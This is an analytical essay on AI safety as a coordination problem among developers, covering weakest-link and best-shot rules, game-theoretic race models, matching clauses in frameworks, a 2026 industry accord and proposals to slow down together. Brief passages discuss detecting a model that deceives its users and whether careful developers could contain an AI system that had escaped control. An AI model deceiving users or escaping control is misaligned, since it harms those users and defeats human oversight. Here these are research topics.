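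According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability. The weakest-link rule partly supports this standard, because another open model adds little to what attackers can do if they can already use an equally capable one without restrictions. But if the limit includes models that only approved customers can use, a developer could stay below it and still release a model far more capable than any the public can already download.

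### When one developer's work protects everyone

Contrary to the premise about offsetting, some work by a single developer can reduce the danger from all the others. If one company discovers and publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, every developer can use it, and the discovery has to happen only once. Blomquist and colleagues argue for concentrating resources on a few key technical problems of this kind, while ensuring the solutions can spread worldwide.

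The benefit still depends on who adopts the method, because the danger from a careless developer remains if that developer ignores it. So although discovery follows the best-shot rule, adoption may follow the weakest-link rule. A good discovery can still lower the cost of safety, which in Varian's model leads even the least motivated developer to choose a higher level of it.

Sharing safety work can also help rivals build stronger models. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which research that makes AI safer also makes it more capable. A company can probably share a procedure for reporting incidents without this effect. Techniques for understanding a model's internal workings are harder to separate from general progress in AI, so companies or governments may keep them secret.

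Software repair is a more direct case, since it can protect people from a careless developer's model without that developer's cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. The programme, Project Glasswing, has a strong best-shot element. Once one capable model finds a flaw and somebody repairs it, everyone who installs the repair is safer, whichever model an attacker later uses.

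Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that AI helps people find and fix them faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He still warns of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, because attackers can use AI to search for the same flaws. Every organisation also has to install the fixes, and the attacks that the NCSC described in November mostly succeeded against organisations that had not dealt with known weaknesses.

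Varian's paper includes a simple model of this contest, in which a system's chance of surviving depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender must make its maximum effort, and the attacks continue anyway. AI lowers costs on both sides, so in this model the outcome depends on whose costs fall further. For defenders, the cost of testing and installing repairs may matter more than the cost of finding flaws.

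People disagree about whether careful developers could offer similar protection against an AI system that had escaped control. Their systems might help detect and contain it, or their research might persuade governments to stop dangerous projects in time. Sceptics reply that attacking is easier than defending, and that a defence strong enough to work might require very centralised control over AI development. If the sceptics are right, the premise that other developers' care cannot offset the harm is most plausible for the most capable systems.

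### Which risks fit which rule

Biological weapons are a better example of a weakest-link risk than cyberattacks. A company can repair its own computers within days, but a person can't do much alone against a new contagious disease, and a vaccine takes time to develop. Once a badly protected model can provide the help an attacker lacks, good safeguards on other models offer little protection. Checks on who can buy dangerous materials could still stop some attackers, so safety does not depend entirely on the model's developer.

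| Risk or task | Rule that fits best | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at developers with similar, independent risks | Summation of risks | A shared cause of failure, which brings the total closer to the weakest-link rule |
| Accidents where one developer is far more dangerous | Approximately weakest-link | The careless developer falling far behind in capability |
| Help with biological weapons | Weakest-link among models capable of the task | Controls on materials, early detection and fast vaccines |
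| Help with cyberattacks | Weakest-link for what attackers can obtain, but victims can partly protect themselves | Flaws in shared software that nobody has repaired |
| Discovery of safety methods | Best-shot | Secrecy, or a careless developer that does not adopt them |
| Bad advice and faulty products | None of the three, because the harm falls mostly on each product's users | Many people or services relying on the same model |

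## Would developers match each other's caution, and what would raise the lowest level?

In the minimum-effort game, nobody gains by doing less than the rest, but an AI developer might. If it cuts its safety work while its rivals keep up theirs, it may release a stronger model sooner and take their customers. Whether developers would match each other's caution depends on how that advantage compares with the extra danger to the developer itself.

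An invented example shows how the size of the risk can change whether developers match each other's caution. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If they take equal care, each has an even chance of winning, but a careless developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. Carelessness by one developer creates a risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and carelessness by the other adds no further risk, so safety follows the weakest-link rule. The table gives a developer's expected winnings.

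| Own choice | 20% risk, rival careful | 20% risk, rival careless | 50% risk, rival careful | 50% risk, rival careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 16 | 50 | 10 |
| Careless | 64 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

With a 20% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, even though each would get 50 if both were careful and only 40 if both were careless. With a 50% risk, each developer does best by matching its rival, as in the minimum-effort game, so it should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful. The game switches from the first kind to the second at a risk of 37.5%, where a developer facing a careful rival expects 50 whether it is careful or careless.

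Early work on AI races focused on the prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled developers who choose once how much safety to give up for speed, and found that a leader takes more risk when it has a close competitor. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists factors that would make cooperation more likely, including greater trust, a smaller loss for a developer that is careful alone and a smaller gain for one that is careless alone. It matters which game developers are playing because, as the paper also points out, anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a coordination game, but not the reverse.

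### When restraint can hold

Real developers can speed up or slow down in response to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this continuously, each choosing a speed from 0 (a complete stop) to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the safety level. The less advanced firm adds nothing to the risk, so restraint follows the weakest-link rule, in which one firm's restraint achieves nothing if the other goes further ahead.

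The firms can race, with both at top speed, or pace, with both advancing only as fast as safety does. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Let h be the constant disaster rate that would hurt a racing firm as much as the risk it actually faces, which may rise as the race goes on. Starting level with each other and with safety, the firms face three possibilities:

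- If h is below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If h is between (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g) × α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The factor 1 − g is the speed a firm gives up by pacing. When both firms pace, each loses growth from its own progress but avoids damage from its rival's, so its net loss is α − β per unit of speed given up. A firm that paces alone loses the full α per unit. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

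Between those thresholds, the firms are in much the same position as the students in the minimum-effort game. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where h is 0.9, a firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up. Slowing is the better choice if the rival will then pace too, but if the rival will race regardless, the leader earns about 1.5% less by slowing than by racing immediately. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do, even though the risk is the same in both cases.

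The third possibility has no counterpart in the minimum-effort game, where everyone choosing the lowest effort is always an equilibrium. It arises because a leader controls the risk for as long as it stays ahead. By holding back, the leader can create a period of safety even if its rival never slows, and if the risk is large enough, that safety is worth giving up some of its lead.

Pacing also has to begin early enough. If safety is already far behind, firms keep racing because waiting for it to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed in the meantime. Faster safety research helps by reducing what firms give up when they pace. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the thresholds to 0.1 and 0.2.

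Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g) times that delay. If g is one half, a six-month delay gives it a lead of three months' progress at top speed before the rival can react. In the middle range of risk, firms therefore keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to track models before deployment, which would shorten or remove the delay.

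Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter racing. In Tan's model, the winner takes almost everything and the rival is already racing. Waiting offers no protection because the rival may cause the catastrophe anyway. The risk lowers the payoffs from racing and waiting alike, so it cancels out when the developer compares them. The same thing happens in the invented example when the rival is careless. Raising the risk from 20% to 50% shrinks both payoffs in the same proportion, so carelessness still has the higher payoff.

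Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a high enough risk turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. That model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan's covers a race under way. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also already developing, but they can still respond to each other's restraint. The models differ mainly on whether a developer that slows down can expect others to slow down too. If it can, a larger danger makes cooperation easier; otherwise, the size of the danger has no effect.

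### The prize for arriving first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the incentive the prize creates. Three identical companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research into stronger AI models. Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that reaches the end of this period sooner has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

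| Situation | Computing power spent on stronger models | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that is best for the three jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures come from an illustrative calibration, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend 50%. If racing instead carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that probability to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for less of the difference.

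On these assumptions, a company that fully understands the danger still has a strong reason to hurry. Under a common rule, the companies would accept another month's delay if it reduced the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points, but a racing company would want a reduction of 8.3 points. Of the difference, 7.5 points come from the chance of taking the prize from a rival and only 0.5 from ignoring the danger to others.

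If one company alone adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. One company's restraint helps because the companies' hazards add up in Gan's model, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule it would achieve nothing. Even if the rivals did not slow, removing most of one company's hazard would cut the probability to about 61%, so most of the benefit comes from that company's own restraint.

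### Matching clauses in safety frameworks

Some developers have written this dependence on rivals into their safety frameworks. In the current version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework for legal compliance, but wrote that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach.

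Whether OpenAI could meet its own condition about overall risk depends on how risks from different developers combine. The clause is easier to defend for misuse, where a rival's unprotected model may already be the weak link, than for accidents, whose risks can add up across developers. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition, and its chief executive can overrule the company's safety advisers, as *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* points out.

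Anthropic also offers to be more cautious if its rivals are. The July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) includes "competitor-contingent commitments", which are intended to make Anthropic follow its own recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, some protections apply whatever rivals do, including those against help with chemical and biological weapons.

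Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its February 2025 framework, where it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. When it announced that version, Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of advanced models a "collective-action problem", because one developer's measures lose much of their social value if others do not adopt them. The company updated the framework in April 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, still lists the company's acknowledgement that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them.

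These statements are evidence that developers expect to take account of one another, but they don't show that any developer has yet relaxed or tightened a safeguard in response. A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards makes it less risky to start out careful, since the developer can retreat if others don't follow, but it also allows one careless release to lower standards at several companies. A promise to match higher standards avoids that danger but has no effect while every developer is waiting for the others.

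### How developers differ from the students

In some ways developers are better placed to coordinate than the large groups in the Texas experiments. Only a few developers are at the frontier, they deal with each other repeatedly, and their leaders can talk. In the laboratory, small groups, lasting partnerships and even non-binding messages all helped players coordinate.

But the students won nothing for beating one another, so they had little reason to mislead each other. A developer that plans to race gains if its promises persuade others to slow down. The students also learned the group's lowest effort after every round, whereas developers can hide their most capable models and how good their precautions are. And a bad round cost a student well under a dollar. Askell and colleagues expect repeated contact to help developers cooperate, because each can punish rivals that cheat, but they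 warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once.

### Common standards and audits

Most AI risk management is still voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to require such practices by law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is meant to set a common minimum. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, set up internal teams to check that the controls work, hire independent auditors and have independent board committees oversee the results. Reuters reported in December that the teams and auditors must be in place by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

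Audits could help most where developers are willing to be careful if they trust the others to be. But the Accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, so a signatory may learn little about its rivals. The Accord also leaves out the Chinese developers of open-weight models, who may well set the lowest level of protection against misuse.

The Accord also doesn't limit speed, so Gan argues that it will not slow the race. In his model, raising the share of computing power that every company uses for safety research from 5% to 25% cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The companies offset part of the gain by moving computing power from customers to capability research, whose share rises from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4%.

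Standards can reduce safety if they apply to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. Both invest in safety and share revenue that increases with the safety of the final product.

Suppose that, without regulation, the developer contributes 1 unit of safety and the specialist adds 2, for a total of 3. The developer receives 2 in revenue for each unit in the final product and spends 1 on its contribution, so it earns 5. A regulator now requires the specialist's final product to have at least 2.6 units. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply all 2.6. The developer then earns 5.2, and the product is less safe than before. These numbers are invented, but they follow from the simplest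 version of the model with fixed revenue shares. Requiring the developer to contribute at least 1 as well would restore the total to 3. Laufer and colleagues find more generally that well-chosen standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off.

### Helping the least careful developer

Under the weakest-link rule, careful contributors may do better to help the least willing one than to spend more on themselves. In the earlier example of the ten islanders, building one more unit of protection would leave the reluctant tenth islander $1 worse off and each of the others $1 better off. If the other nine each gave the tenth 12 cents, the tenth would receive $1.08 and everyone would come out ahead. In 2002, the economists Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler compared giving money with giving the good in kind, which here would mean building part of the tenth islander's dike.

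But free riding can return at this stage. No islander would pay the whole subsidy, because it costs more than the $1 each would gain, and each would prefer the others to pay.

In-kind help looks more suitable than cash for AI. A struggling company could spend a cash subsidy on faster development, and it could also divert donated computing power from safety work to capability research. Ready-made safeguards, security assistance and free testing are harder to divert. Askell and colleagues recommend joint safety research partly because it reduces what every developer must spend to be careful. Such help does more for a developer that lacks money or expertise than for one that skimps on safety because it hopes to win.

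That developer needs a weaker incentive to win. Tan proposes that the winner share its prize with the losers, and that developers be liable for the harm they cause. Nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, so liability would have to work by deterring unsafe deployment beforehand. Askell and colleagues recount a promise related to prize-sharing that OpenAI made in 2018. OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

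### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

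Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had named the same four men in April. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she asked why such powerful people, who all say that AI poses a huge danger, could not agree to a mutual pause. She thought they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to verify a deal. She also asked what exactly the obstacle was with China's leader, and whether reason or incentives really could not sway him.

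Her argument is persuasive if developers are in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both sides want restraint and mainly lack confidence in each other. A few people can build that confidence much more easily than a large anonymous group. Her argument is weaker if Gan is right about the prize, because each company would then gain by breaking the agreement even if it expected the others to keep it. Events since April partly support her. Within five months, all four leaders had endorsed slowing down, but the Accord their companies signed that same month set no limit on speed.

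Slowing down together also carries a legal risk for developers. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

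The plaintiffs' concern has a sound basis in economics. Askell and colleagues observe that a price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it. The law rightly stops those companies from solving it at their customers' expense. A slowdown delays better products, but it may also protect people who never buy them. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim an exemption would be harmless.
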